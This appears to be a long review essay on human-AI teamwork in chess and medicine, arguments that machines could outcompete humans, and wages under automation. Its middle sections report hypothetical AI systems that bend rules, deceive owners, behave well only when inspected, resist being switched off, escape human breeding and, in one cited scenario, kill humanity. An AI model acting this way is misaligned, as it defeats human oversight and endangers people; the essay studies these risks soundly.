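Shoresh and Loewenstein separated expertise from this sense of whom to trust by simulating chess teams. They paired Maia, a program that imitates good amateur players, with Leela, which learned by playing against itself. Whenever the two proposed different moves, a third program, the manager, chose between them. When the partners were about equally strong, Maia alone took 40% of the available points against a fixed opponent. With a strong chess program as manager, the team took about 50% at best. It took 54% with a manager that started with no knowledge of chess and learned only from results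 which partner to trust in which position. With a manager that could see how the game would go after each move, the team took 80%.

When the researchers used much stronger versions of Leela, the first two managers no longer did better than Leela alone. The manager with foresight still gained a good deal by following Maia on a few decisive moves. A weaker partner can therefore still be useful even when it has become too hard to tell when to follow its moves.

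### Experiments with people

The broadest evidence on real teams of people and AI predates the current models. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, which gave 370 comparisons of people alone, AI alone and the two together. Differences were measured in Hedges' *g*, the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores. On average, the combinations did 0.23 worse than whichever of the two did better alone (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39), but 0.64 better than people alone. A manager who compared assisted staff only with unassisted staff would conclude that the partnership was a success, and might never learn that the AI did better alone.

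Whether combining people and AI helped depended on which was better alone. When people were better, the combination outperformed them by 0.46, but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54. The reversal appeared in one set of experiments that used the same design for different tasks. The AI was right 73% of the time when spotting fake hotel reviews, compared with 55% for people and 69% for the two together. It was also right 73% of the time when identifying birds, but people were right 81% of the time and the combination 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the machine, which would fit the calculation for the hundred patients.

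In more than 95% of the systems that "When combinations of humans and AI are useful" reviewed, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Most of the tasks were choices between fixed options, and on those the combinations scored 0.27 standard deviations below the better of the person or the AI working alone. On tasks such as writing text or making images, they scored 0.19 above it, but there were so few measurements that the true effect could be zero. The review left out tasks that neither people nor AI could do alone, so it may have missed some of the most useful partnerships.

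In medicine, AI is now often more capable than doctors. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) describes a Harvard and Beth Israel Deaconess study in which an OpenAI reasoning model matched and often outperformed doctors. Across 76 emergency cases, the gap was widest at triage, when staff know least about the patient. The model's triage diagnosis was right or nearly right 67.1% of the time, compared with 50.0% to 55.3% for physicians, according to epocrates. The researchers gave the model only text, so it could not see or examine patients.

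Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports a wider gap between AI and physicians. Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, works through a simulated case in stages, asking for information and ordering tests. It correctly diagnosed 83% of 304 very hard cases from The New England Journal of Medicine. Physicians correctly diagnosed 36% with textbooks and online references, and 22% without them. On more typical emergency cases, MAI-DxO scored 80% and physicians 47%. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) points out that Microsoft compared the system with individual physicians, not teams of specialists, and that simulations cannot show whether patients would recover more often. The study also did not test doctors working with the AI.

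The scores still allow a rough estimate of what a doctor could add, assuming she is equally likely to be right about a case whether or not the AI is. In 100 of the very hard cases, only the doctor would be right in about 6 and only the AI in about 53. Someone who always picked the right answer when only one of them had it would raise the score from 83 to 89. But to avoid lowering the score, a real doctor would have to be nearly nine times as likely to override the AI when only she was right as when only the AI was right. If the two tend to fail on the same cases, she can add even less.

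A person adds more if she and the AI make different kinds of mistake, and a 2025 study suggests that they do. Researchers analysed over 40,000 diagnoses of more than 2,100 written cases, according to the Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses*. Groups that mixed doctors and AI models did better than doctors or models alone, because some of their errors cancelled out. UCSF CODEX's *Human-AI collaboratives improve DxEx* explains that the researchers collected the answers separately and then combined them, so no doctor had to decide when to overrule a model. Doctors can therefore supply useful information even if they are bad at making that decision, provided that someone else combines the answers.

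It is less clear which part of the diagnosis doctors should supply. In HealthDay's *Large Language Models Perform Poorly for Differential Diagnosis* (2026), Arya Rao and colleagues found that models were accurate on the final diagnosis but weaker at listing the conditions that might explain a patient's symptoms. That would leave doctors to consider the other possible conditions. But in the Harvard study, physicians who rated such lists without knowing who had written them judged the model's to be at least as good as those of attending physicians.

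In software, automatic tests can often show which of two programs works, so nobody needs to know whether a person or an AI is generally more reliable. The person's main contribution is then to decide what to test. But tests can miss mistakes they weren't designed to detect, such as GPT-6 Astra's faulty settings in Epoch's trial. A reviewer can catch those even if the model writes better code.

### Goals, consent and accountability

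Someone has to decide what a diagnostic system should aim for before anyone can score its performance. Microsoft also tried a version of MAI-DxO that used fewer tests, and it scored 81% on the hard cases instead of 83%. Whether two percentage points are worth the extra tests depends on who pays for them, what else the money could buy and how much patients mind having them. Patients can have a reasonable opinion about this tradeoff, and so can a doctor who gets only 36% of the diagnoses right.

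Consent depends even less on accuracy. If an AI correctly predicts that a singer with throat cancer would choose radiotherapy over an operation that might damage her voice, she still hasn't agreed to it. Someone has to ask her, because the decision is hers. She also needs to understand the options, so an AI that described them selectively could leave her without a real choice.

A person who is less accurate than the machine can still be held accountable. Patients can question or sue a doctor who signs a treatment plan, and a regulator can take away her licence. Her signature is a real check only if she has the time and authority to withhold it. But if she often withholds it when the machine is right, her patients get worse treatment. One way to limit this harm is to divide the work in advance, so that the machine makes the diagnosis and people decide what to do about it. Vaccaro and colleagues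 found only three experiments that gave the person and the AI separate parts of a task. The combinations beat the better partner by 0.22 on average, but with so few experiments that difference could easily be due to chance.

These roles mainly give people political relevance. Better diagnosis by AI makes a doctor's opinion less useful, but patients keep the right to refuse treatment for as long as hospitals and courts uphold it.

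### Designing AI to collaborate

David Autor, a labour economist at MIT, argues that people can design AI to work with experts instead of replacing them. In *A Better Way to Think About AI*, Autor and Manyika (2025) distinguish automation tools, such as automatic gearboxes, from collaboration tools, such as stethoscopes. A gearbox has to work almost perfectly because the driver has handed the job over to it, while a stethoscope can be useful despite its limitations because a doctor interprets what she hears. Autor and Manyika think the worst designs are meant to replace an expert but fall short, and then depend on that expert in an emergency.

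Autor and Manyika's main example is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009. Ice blocked the plane's airspeed sensors, the autopilot switched off, and a startled crew with little recent practice at flying by hand stalled an aircraft that could still fly. Autor and Manyika prefer the head-up display, which projects flight data into the pilot's line of sight while she keeps flying. Airlines have found that pilots who use it have fewer tail strikes and burst tyres than automatic landing systems.

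Autor and Manyika cite a 2024 MIT study of a radiology AI tool that was more accurate than two-thirds of radiologists. Access to its predictions did not make the radiologists more accurate on average. They often overruled confident predictions and often followed uncertain ones even when their own judgment was better. Autor and Manyika blame the tool's design, because it did not explain its predictions and could not use the medical histories the doctors had. They want AI that explains its reasoning and signals its uncertainty, so that an expert can find the source of a disagreement.

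In terms of the hundred patients, such a design should raise *a* and lower *b*. Vaccaro and colleagues give some reason to doubt this, since neither explanations nor confidence ratings made a significant difference across their experiments. But most of those systems could not discuss a case, and a conversation might work better than a printed explanation. Autor and Manyika also cite the study of mixed diagnostic groups. That study shows the benefit of combining independent answers, but they mistakenly describe it as a trial in which doctors reviewed the models' suggestions.

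Critics reply that no design can preserve a human contribution that the machine no longer needs. The Algorithmic Bridge's *Here's Why We Are Living During the Most Beautifully Balanced Era* predicts that the human share of intellectual work will fall towards zero, and notes that a grandmaster who rejects a modern chess program's advice almost certainly picks a worse move. If the machine in the example learned to diagnose four of the five patients whom only the doctor got right, it would score 94, and a perfect referee would still score 95, just one patient more. To improve on the machine's score, the doctor would have to be more than twenty times as likely to override it when she was right as when the machine was right.

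A commenter objected to Gwern that games with complete information and limited options are a poor guide to the rest of life. Gwern replied that enthusiasts for centaurs, or human-computer teams, had been happy to generalise from chess while centaurs were winning. But the objection has some force, because a chess program has complete information about the board, while a medical AI has only the information it receives. A doctor who examines the patient can therefore add information, however well the machine reasons. That advantage will shrink as machines gather more information themselves. Microsoft plans a hospital study in which patients will interact directly with MAI-DxO.

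In Reese's *How to Survive the A.I. Revolution* (2022), the Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson argues that the largest benefits come from people using machines to do things that nobody could do before. Such work would keep people useful as long as they can do some part of it better than the machine, but this is no reason to expect that there will always be such a part.

Autor and Manyika grant that collaboration between people and AI is not always better, and that AI may in time diagnose patients better by itself. Writing in August 2025, they expected full automation of expert work to stay out of reach for most of the next decade, so their disagreement with the critics is largely about timing. They also warn that people could lose their role sooner through lack of practice. If AI takes over the routine cases that junior doctors learn from, fewer doctors will become good enough to notice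 its mistakes.

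## The argument that machines will outcompete humans

Pessimists about AI think that people who fall behind machines will lose more than their jobs. A worker replaced by a better worker can still live well on savings or a pension, but pessimists expect *outcompetition*, the loss of resources, roles or numbers to a rival that grows or performs better. They think it could happen without a war and without any machine wishing people harm.

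*Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000) brought this idea to a wide audience. Bill Joy, then chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, recalled meeting Ray Kurzweil in a hotel bar in 1998 and reading part of his next book, in which Kurzweil predicted that people would gain near immortality by merging with robots. Joy was most troubled by a passage Kurzweil had quoted from Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs had killed three people. Kaczynski argued that if machines did everything better than people, people might become so dependent on them that turning them off "would amount to suicide". If a small elite kept control instead, everyone else would be superfluous and would live only as long as the elite allowed. Joy thought Kaczynski was criminally insane but saw some merit in his reasoning.

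He found support for it in a book by Hans Moravec, a leading roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University. "Biological species almost never survive encounters with superior competitors," Moravec wrote. His example was the placental mammals that crossed the land bridge from North to South America. By his account, they wiped out almost all the southern marsupials within a few thousand years because the northern animals' bodies and brains worked slightly better.

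Moravec expected robots to do the same to humans in a completely free market. Robot industries would compete with one another for matter, energy and space, driving prices beyond what humans could afford. This could happen without anyone intending it, just as bankers can bid up a city's rents and drive out its nurses without meaning to. Moravec thought governments could delay the outcome, perhaps for a long time, by taxing the robot industries and using the money to support people. He still expected robots to replace humanity eventually, but this troubled him less than it did Joy because he thought of robots as humanity's children.

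His example is weaker than he supposed. Francisco Prevosti and colleagues argued in 2013 that South America's marsupial-like predators had mostly died out before their northern counterparts arrived. Opossums also spread north from South America and still live in North America. Being outperformed endangers a species, but how much depends on what the two rivals need and how they meet.

### Selection among machines

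Moravec imagined a contest between humans and robots. In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), Nick Bostrom argued that people who had uploaded their minds might face a similar contest among themselves. Uploads could copy themselves at will, so whichever kind made the most copies would soon predominate. In one of his scenarios, uploads buy more efficient software to replace parts of their minds, until nothing conscious remains. In another, they stay conscious but give up play, art, friendship and humour, because these take time away from working or copying themselves. Uploads that kept what makes life worth living would be at a disadvantage against those that gave it up.

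Bostrom offered these scenarios as possibilities, not forecasts. He thought the only remedy under some conditions would be a *singleton*, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top, which could be a democratic world government. It could tax or restrict the ways of life that would otherwise crowd out better ones. If he is right, merging with machines does not protect people from being outcompeted, because it makes them competitors too.

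Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, makes the fullest evolutionary case about AI itself in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). The paper starts from three conditions that the biologist Richard Lewontin set out for natural selection. Individuals must vary, later ones must resemble earlier ones, and some variants must spread faster than others. Animals meet these conditions through genes and sex, but the conditions don't require either.

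Hendrycks expects AI systems to vary because companies, armies and private users will want different ones, and because a varied group often makes better decisions than any single system. He considers whether this would give people a lasting place in such groups, much as a less accurate doctor can improve a team's diagnoses. He thinks it might at first, but that once AI systems are far more capable, people would add no more than toddlers would to a jury of adults.

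AI systems also inherit traits from earlier ones, since engineers copy code, reuse training data and designs, and adapt earlier models, and one system can imitate another. They differ in fitness because companies copy the systems that succeed and drop the others. Hendrycks adds that selection could work far faster on AI than on animals, since many generations of software might pass in the time it takes to raise one child.

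Hendrycks's argument becomes alarming only with the further premise that selection will favour selfish systems. Web browsers, he notes, meet the same three conditions, and people don't fear them. He gives several reasons for the premise. An agent told never to break the law has fewer options than one told not to get caught, so the second will tend to earn more. A system that only appears useful may sell as well as one that is useful. A system that has become part of a power grid or a bank is hard to remove. Animals evolve to help one another mostly when they are related or can return favours. AI systems are not related to people, and once they surpass people at everything, they would have little to gain from human favours.

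"Selfish" here describes behaviour that spreads a system at the expense of others, whether or not the system intends this. An AI system that takes over a task and leaves people jobless counts as selfish, and in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) Hendrycks and two colleagues apply the word to a system that helps people develop AI that is more intelligent but harder to interpret. The definition is so broad that it also covers a dishwasher that replaces a kitchen porter. Selection may well favour selfishness of this kind, but it takes more argument to show that selection would also produce systems that deceive their owners or resist being switched off.

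A small advantage is enough for a trait to spread. Suppose that one AI agent in ten bends the rules, and that whenever companies renew their agents, they make 1.2 copies of each rule-bender and one copy of each honest agent. Hendrycks cites the Price equation, a general mathematical description of how selection changes a trait. If the copies are exact, it gives the change in the rule-benders' share, *p*, as

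Δ*p* = Cov(*w*, *z*) / *w̄*.

Here *z* is 1 for a rule-bender and 0 for an honest agent, *w* is the number of copies each agent leaves, and *w̄* is the average of *w*. The covariance of *z* and *w*, which measures how much rule-bending and copying vary together, is 0.018, and *w̄* is 1.02. The share of rule-benders therefore rises from 10% to 11.8% in one round. It reaches about half after 12 rounds, which would take a year if a company renewed its agents every month, and 96% after 30.

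### A falling share and an absolute loss

Even so, one side can grow faster than another without the slower side shrinking. Suppose that machine-run firms start with 1% of all output and grow 10% a year, while human-run firms start with 99% and grow 3%. The two produce equal amounts after *t* years, when

99 × 1.03^*t* = 1 × 1.10^*t*,

which gives *t* = ln 99 / ln(1.10/1.03), or about 70 years. Human-run firms have by then fallen from almost all of the economy to half of it, yet they produce nearly eight times as much as they did at the start. After 140 years their share is down to 1% and their output has grown more than sixtyfold. Nobody who works in them need have become poorer.

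That changes if both sides need something whose supply is fixed. Suppose the farmland needed to feed one woman rents for $100 a year and she earns $40,000. Machine-run firms want the same land for solar panels and data centres, and their bids raise the rent by 10% a year, in line with their output. Her income grows by 3% a year. After about 91 years the rent exceeds her entire income, so she can no longer afford to eat, even though she earns almost $600,000 a year, about fifteen times her starting income.

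The figures are invented, but the mechanism is Moravec's, and it depends on several conditions. Machines would have to want the land that feeds people and find it cheaper to outbid them than to build in a desert or in space. The government would have to have left the land open to uses other than farming, and the woman would have to be a tenant. If she owned the field, the rising rent would make her rich, and if she owned shares in the machine-run firms, she would also profit from their growth. It is unclear whether people could keep such property once machines no longer needed their work.

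A falling share of output can hurt people sooner in contests decided by relative strength. A side with 1% of output is unlikely to win a war or a lobbying battle against a side with 99%, however rich it has become in absolute terms. It may lose political relevance long before anyone goes hungry, and may then be unable to protect the laws that keep its land out of the market.

### Breeding and going feral

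In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development meets Lewontin's three conditions, but object that dog breeding does too. Breeders killed aggressive dogs or kept them from mating, which made many breeds meek and obedient. The traits that evolve depend on who controls reproduction. Farmers breed animals for the traits they want instead of those that help animals survive in the wild.

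Boudry and Friederich regard AI as domesticated because people still decide which systems to train, release and withdraw. They would expect animal-like selfishness if AI systems went *feral*, meaning they copied themselves without human supervision and competed for computing time and money. Even the history of browsers fits their account better than Hendrycks's. Users abandoned Internet Explorer because it was slow and insecure, so selection favored what users wanted.

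A breeder's control over the rule-bending agents depends on how many of them inspectors catch. If inspectors catch and delete one rule-bender in six before each round of copying, the advantage disappears, since 1.2 × 5/6 = 1. If they catch one in four, rule-bending dies out. If they catch only one in twenty, rule-benders still grow to half the population after 17 rounds. Inspection also favours rule-benders that happen to behave well whenever someone is checking.

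Boudry and Friederich reply that an agent which hides its selfish aims in order to survive must already have such aims, so deception cannot explain where they came from. If selfishness built up gradually over many generations, designers would also have many chances to notice it and select against it. This is a good answer to the worry about a scheming machine, but a weaker one to deception that nobody planned. A stick insect deceives birds without having any aims, because its disguise evolved as birds ate the insects that looked less like sticks. In the same way, tests that miss some faults could favour AI systems whose faults are well hidden.

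A domesticated system isn't necessarily safe, as Boudry and Friederich acknowledge. People breed some dogs to fight, and an army could breed AI to kill. Hendrycks's worry about competition also applies to domestication, because rival breeders may have to select for whatever wins. If one company's cautious sales agent loses customers to another's ruthless one, the first company will be tempted to relax its rules, even if all its employees would prefer honest agents.

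Boudry and Friederich respond that aviation and nuclear power became safer while companies and states competed. Airlines that neglect safety lose passengers and have to pay damages. The security failures exposed by the 1988 Lockerbie bombing led to costly settlements and contributed to Pan Am's bankruptcy. Boudry and Friederich concede that AI will be harder to regulate, because it has many more uses and its makers understand its workings less well. Another difference is that passengers risk their lives on a dangerous airline, which gives them a strong reason to choose a safe one, whereas the buyer of a ruthless AI sales agent keeps the profit while the people it misleads bear the loss. Hendrycks compares the selection of AI to a market in which successful companies pollute, and pollution fell mainly where laws made polluters pay.

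Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry, two evolutionary biologists and an AI researcher, argued against the comparison of AI with livestock in a 2026 paper. Their main objection, which Boudry quotes in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, is that farmers select animals for traits that don't affect control of the herd, such as the taste of milk, whereas AI companies select for cognitive ability, the trait that gives people control over animals. The three scientists add that anyone can copy and modify a model whose weights are public. Even if a company breeds its model to be docile, others may then select its descendants for holding users' attention or evading filters.

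Boudry replies that dogs had thousands of breeders too, and that differing tastes make it less likely that all AI will converge on one type. This holds where tastes differ, but if most breeders want to beat their rivals, they may all favour the same traits. He also insists that if someone breeds AI to be addictive, the harm comes from human greed, as with cigarettes, and not from blind evolution. This is a fair point about causes, but people would be harmed either way.

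In Tierra, a well-known experiment, software evolved without a breeder. Small programs copied themselves and competed for memory and processing time in a sealed computer environment, and parasites soon appeared that exploited other programs. Müller and his co-authors fear that AI research is gradually moving towards such conditions. They cite the Darwin Gödel Machine, in which coding agents rewrite their own code and produce modified offspring. Boudry counts this as breeding because which agents reproduce depends largely on tests chosen by humans.

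If AI systems did go feral, efforts to remove them could make the survivors harder to remove, as antibiotics do with bacteria. Boudry thinks it plausible that some will eventually escape, by accident or because someone releases them. He expects an arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, in which neither side wins for good, and notes that parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction. He admits that early humans were an exception, since they helped exterminate several species of large animals, but answers that those animals had no defenders, while feral AI would have to fight domesticated AI. On this view, people's safety would depend on the machines guarding them, and people would need to be able to control or trust those machines.

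Both sides agree that uncontrolled evolution of AI would be a grave threat, but they disagree about how near it is. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, invoke the precautionary principle, under which uncertainty about a serious threat is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against it. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, want regulators to measure whether a given deployment has acquired the means to evolve. Unlike the argument over analogies, such a measure could show when breeding was giving way to uncontrolled evolution.

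Boudry and Friederich suggest that superintelligent AI would design its own successors with foresight rather than leave them to blind evolution. This removes a reason to expect selfish machines, but pessimists can reply that a machine that plans its successors well could displace people just as thoroughly as one that evolved. Boudry and Friederich grant that one might loosely describe some of these scenarios as AI outcompeting humans.

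### Separate niches and common rules

According to the *competitive exclusion principle* in ecology, two species limited by exactly the same resource cannot coexist indefinitely, because the one that can survive on less of it will take over. Species with different limits can share a habitat for millions of years. Sherwin (2024) applies a similar idea to AI in *Pan-Evo*, suggesting that AI might do little harm to people if both behave intelligently, because the environments that suit them best are vastly different. Machines do not need air, food or warmth, and might do better in orbit than on Earth.

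It is reasonable to hope that machines and people will occupy separate niches in the long run. Early on, though, machines would share people's power lines, land and water, because people have built the computers where people already are. Separate needs would not guarantee safety later either, since a factory can ruin a meadow without having any use for the grass. Niches would protect people only if machines left human habitats alone on their way to better ones, and continued to do so even when returning would bring some small advantage.

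Rules could make up for the lack of natural boundaries. Moravec relied on taxes and on laws requiring robot industries to be "nice", and Hendrycks accepts that global coordination could prevent the competition his argument depends on. Human societies already restrict competition in this way, without requiring people to outperform anyone. A hospital may not take one patient's kidney to give to another who would pay more for it, and planning laws stop farmland from going to the highest bidder.

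The usual reply is that rules need an enforcer, and enforcers also compete with one another. A country that restricted its machines might fall behind one that did not, so Bostrom thought the authority might have to be global. Nations have sometimes kept agreements that put them at a disadvantage, so the reply is not conclusive. It does imply that any rules people make while they hold power must last after they lose it. Whether states could agree on such rules in time is a separate dispute.

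### Intelligence and the drive to dominate

In *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026), the psychologist Steven Pinker doubts that superior machines would want to take anything from people, as he did in *Enlightenment Now* (2018). He argued in the earlier book that intelligence is the ability to find means to an end and does not supply the end. Humans have both intelligence and a taste for conquest because both evolved in a competitive struggle, but a mind that engineers design need not share that taste.

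In 2026, Pinker criticized *AI 2027*, a scenario that the blogger Scott Alexander wrote with the AI Futures Project. In one of its endings, a superintelligent AI builds factories and solar panels around human settlements for about three months, then kills almost everyone with biological weapons because people are in the way. Alexander has put the chance that AI will wipe out humanity between one in five and one in three.

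The AI in that ending has no drive to conquer, and its behaviour illustrates the standard reply to Pinker. Steve Omohundro and Bostrom argued that a system with almost any goal has reason to gather resources and keep itself running. An AI told to prove theorems would prove more of them with more computers, and would prove none if someone switched it off. This argument, known as *instrumental convergence*, does not depend on evolution either, so it would still stand even if Boudry and Friederich were right about breeding.

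The argument does not show that every capable machine would seize whatever resources it could. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) stress in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that whether resources become useful to a system depends on the system and its constraints. An AI whose goal is to prove one theorem by Friday, on the computer it already has, gains little by seizing a power station, while an AI whose only goal is to prove as many theorems as possible gains a great deal. Designers may be able to choose between such goals, although it is hard to be sure which one a trained system has acquired.

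Boudry offers chess programs as evidence for Pinker's side. People have selected them for playing strength for decades, and they are no harder to control than they were when people could beat them. But a chess program can only choose moves on a board. It cannot order more processors, and Boudry and Friederich themselves describe its goal as short-sighted and narrowly confined. Chess programs show that great ability at one task does not create ambition, but they are poor evidence about a system that plans for months and can spend money.

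Moravec's argument does not depend on how this dispute ends. In the farmland example, the firms that raise the rent do not want to dominate the tenant and may not know that she exists. They need only a use for the land and permission to bid. Pinker can reply that people would design the firms and write the property laws, and would hardly let themselves starve. That reply depends on people keeping enough control to go on writing the laws.

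Sienicki and Sienicki also warn against moving too quickly from predicting severe harm to predicting extinction. People live in many places and can adapt, so anyone who predicts extinction must explain why rescue, adaptation and recovery would all fail. For example, high rents alone would not kill a village that owned its fields and could defend them. Pessimists can more easily defend a prediction of permanent disempowerment, in which people survive, perhaps comfortably, but can no longer influence where civilisation goes.

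### How often people make the argument

The argument that machines will outcompete humans is less common in public debate than its long history might suggest. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to extract the reasoning of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast, which interviews many prominent AI researchers and entrepreneurs. They covered almost all of its first 493 episodes, from 2018 to March 2026, and broke each argument into a chain of premises. They found 209 conclusions about existential risk, 106 of them pessimistic.

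| Argument about existential risk | Chains | Speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Misaligned superintelligence eliminates humanity | 14 | 12 |
| AI makes humans obsolete and succeeds them | 7 | 6 |
| AI lacks evolved drives, so it has no motive to threaten humanity | 6 | 5 |
| Competitive selection leads to AI dominance | 2 | 1 |

Only one speaker therefore made an argument like Hendrycks's, while five made a point like Pinker's. One other guest accepted that technology carries people along as they merge with it, but feared that it would still surpass or harm them if it acted against human survival. Podcast guests are not a representative sample of experts, and the counts show how often people make an argument, not how good it is.

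The argument that humans will become obsolete begins with AI matching or exceeding people across broad areas of thought. People would then have nothing necessary to contribute and would become a bottleneck. AI systems would take over the dominant role on Earth, either because they can copy themselves and operate independently or because they are the next stage of development. Koçak and colleagues do not test which of these steps matters most. Across the existential-risk debate, they trace 40% of root disagreements to claims about causes, 26% to forecasts, and only 11% to values. Optimists and pessimists mostly want the same outcome and disagree about what will happen.

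The argument probably depends most on the claim that machines could become independent of people. Machines that needed people to run their power stations and chip factories would have a practical reason to keep them alive, even if people were slow. They would lose that reason once they could build, power and repair themselves. People's fate would then depend on the machines' goals, on whether both needed the same resources, and on whether anyone could still stop the machines. Calling AI the next stage adds no reason to expect displacement, since a new stage can coexist with the old one, as animals do with bacteria.

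## Wages, ownership and influence when human work is not needed

People can ride along as beneficiaries without keeping pace with machines if they have an income from what machines produce and enough influence to keep it. Today most adults get both partly from working. They earn wages, and the employers and governments that depend on their work have a reason to keep them reasonably content. If machines did that work better, people might still earn something from jobs, live off property they own, or rely on a government to share out what the machines produce.

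### Comparative advantage and the wage ceiling

Economists have an old reason to expect that people would still find work. In 1817 David Ricardo showed that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. Each should concentrate on the goods in which it has a *comparative advantage*, meaning that it gives up less of other goods to make them than the other country would.

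Suppose that in one hour a server running AI can draft 10 contracts or write 20 letters, while a clerk can draft 1 contract or write 4 letters. The server is faster at both. But a letter takes the server half as long as a contract, while a letter takes the clerk only a quarter as long as a contract takes her. If she writes 4 letters, she saves the server 12 minutes, in which it can draft 2 contracts. She could have drafted only 1 in the hour those letters took her. If the server's owner gives her one and a half contracts for the letters, both end up half a contract better off than without the trade.

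Now suppose the server costs $2.50 an hour to rent. It does an hour of the clerk's work in twelve minutes, which costs 50 cents, so no employer will pay her more than 50 cents an hour. If she accepts 40 cents, the employer saves 10 cents and she earns 40 cents she would not otherwise have had, but she can't live on that wage. Ricardo's argument shows that people who are worse at everything can still find something to trade, but it doesn't show that the trade will pay for food.

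The ceiling is sometimes higher. Replacing an hour of a surgeon's work might take hundreds of dollars' worth of computing and robotics, so she could still earn a good deal. A chip shortage would also raise the ceiling, because firms would bid up the price of computing. The ceiling doesn't apply where customers insist on a person, such as a couple who want a human priest to marry them. For most other work, the ceiling falls as programs need less computing to do the same job.

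### The comparison with horses

Wassily Leontief, who won the 1973 Nobel prize in economics, predicted in *The Long-Term Impact of Technology on Employment and Unemployment* (1983) that people would lose their place as the most important factor in production, as horses had on farms when tractors replaced them. In a 1982 passage in Conversable Economist's *Automation and Job Loss* (2016), he reasoned that past experience was no longer a reliable guide because computers were beginning to take over mental work, whereas earlier machines had displaced muscle.

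According to *Learning (more) from horse employment history*, horses also stayed central to the English and later the American economy through 600 years of new technology, and their number per person held steady or rose. Predictions of their decline were repeatedly wrong until engines could do nearly everything a horse did. The number of horses and mules in the United States fell from about 26 million around 1915 to about 3 million by 1960.

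Ordinary statistics might not reveal such a decline while it was happening. *Is Technological Unemployment Inevitable?* (Leontief, 1979) applies the usual measure of productivity, output per worker, to horses and tractors. If a farmer sells nine of ten horses and tractors keep the harvest constant, the harvest per horse rises tenfold, so the last horse appears highly productive shortly before the farmer sells it.

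The comparison with horses fails because people can own property and vote. A mature farm horse ate the yield of about three acres a year, and between 1880 and 1920 farm draft animals consumed the output of roughly 22% of harvested American cropland. When tractors replaced the animals, farmers used that land to grow food and fibre for people. If the horses had owned the land that fed them, they could have rented it to farmers and lived on the income without working. People can own land and shares, and they can vote for governments that tax those who own more. Their prospects therefore depend on how secure their property and voting rights are, and on how many people own any property.

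### What economic models predict about wages

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) divides all human work into small tasks and ranks them by how much computing a machine needs to do them. Machines take over the tasks that need the least computing first, and people do the rest. The economy needs every kind of task, so early automation raises wages by making the whole economy more productive. Later, displaced workers crowd into the few remaining tasks, which puts downward pressure on wages. Investment in new machinery counters this pressure by making human work scarcer relative to machines. If automation outpaces investment, an extra worker eventually adds no more to output than an extra machine, and wages fall to what the machine earns.

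Korinek and Suh simulated four versions of this race.

| Scenario | Pace of automation | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1% of the remaining tasks each year | Keep rising, with output growing about 2% a year |
| Baseline AGI | Every task within 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before automation is complete |
| Aggressive AGI | Every task within 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
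| Bout of automation | Many tasks at once, then a long tail of hard ones | Collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

The AGI scenarios assume that human tasks have a maximum complexity, which is plausible because the brain's computing power is finite. If there were always enough harder tasks for people to move on to, wages could rise forever. Society could also reserve some jobs for people, such as judge or priest. Korinek and Suh find that enough of these "nostalgic jobs" could keep wages growing even when machines could do everything. But *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) stresses that wages can fall even if full automation never arrives, as long as automation is fast enough. Scarce land or minerals also hold wages down. When Korinek and Suh gave such a resource a 10% share of output in the business-as-usual scenario, wages peaked after about ten years.

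These paths make current figures on jobs and pay hard to interpret. Wages rise at first in the baseline scenario, so healthy pay in 2026 would not be evidence against a later collapse. A sudden fall in wages would not prove a permanent collapse either, because wages recover after a bout of automation.

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, looks further ahead. He assumes that machines can do all valuable work with some finite amount of computing, and that the supply of computing grows without limit. He separates *bottleneck* work, which has to expand if the economy is to keep growing, from *supplementary* work, which doesn't. Energy production and science are probably bottlenecks, while crafts and hospitality may not be. Machines eventually take on all the bottleneck work, because a fixed number of people could not keep up with a growing economy. The hourly wage for a skill that competes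 with machines then settles at

*w* = *A* × *c*,

where *c* is the computing needed to replicate an hour of the worker's most computing-intensive task and *A* is the value of one unit of computing. For the clerk, *c* is a fifth of a server-hour and *A* is $2.50, which gives 50 cents. Some supplementary jobs may stay entirely human, but they pay less than the ceiling, because otherwise firms would automate them.

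Restrepo also doubts that people's preference for human contact will protect many jobs. He asks whether parents would keep a sick child from a far better AI doctor because it lacked the human touch. Many would not, though they might still pay to hear a human pianist.

Labour's share of income falls towards zero in his model. By estimates he cites, a human brain performs at most about 10^18 operations a second, and the world's computers might one day perform 10^54. Ten billion brains would then supply about one part in 10^26 of the total computing power.

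Yet Restrepo also proves that total wages never fall below their level before AGI. If a representative tenth of all workers moved to a zone without AI and worked as before, they would produce as much as they used to earn. If they were earning less than that in the AI economy, their move would raise total output, which is impossible in a market that already uses everyone efficiently. This result protects workers only as a group, so a translator could lose her living while a nurse gained. The proof also assumes that the people in the zone need no scarce resource except their own labour. If they need farmland, they must outbid AI firms for it. Restrepo replies that AI could help expand the supply of land and energy, and that people own the land anyway, so wages and rents together would still rise.

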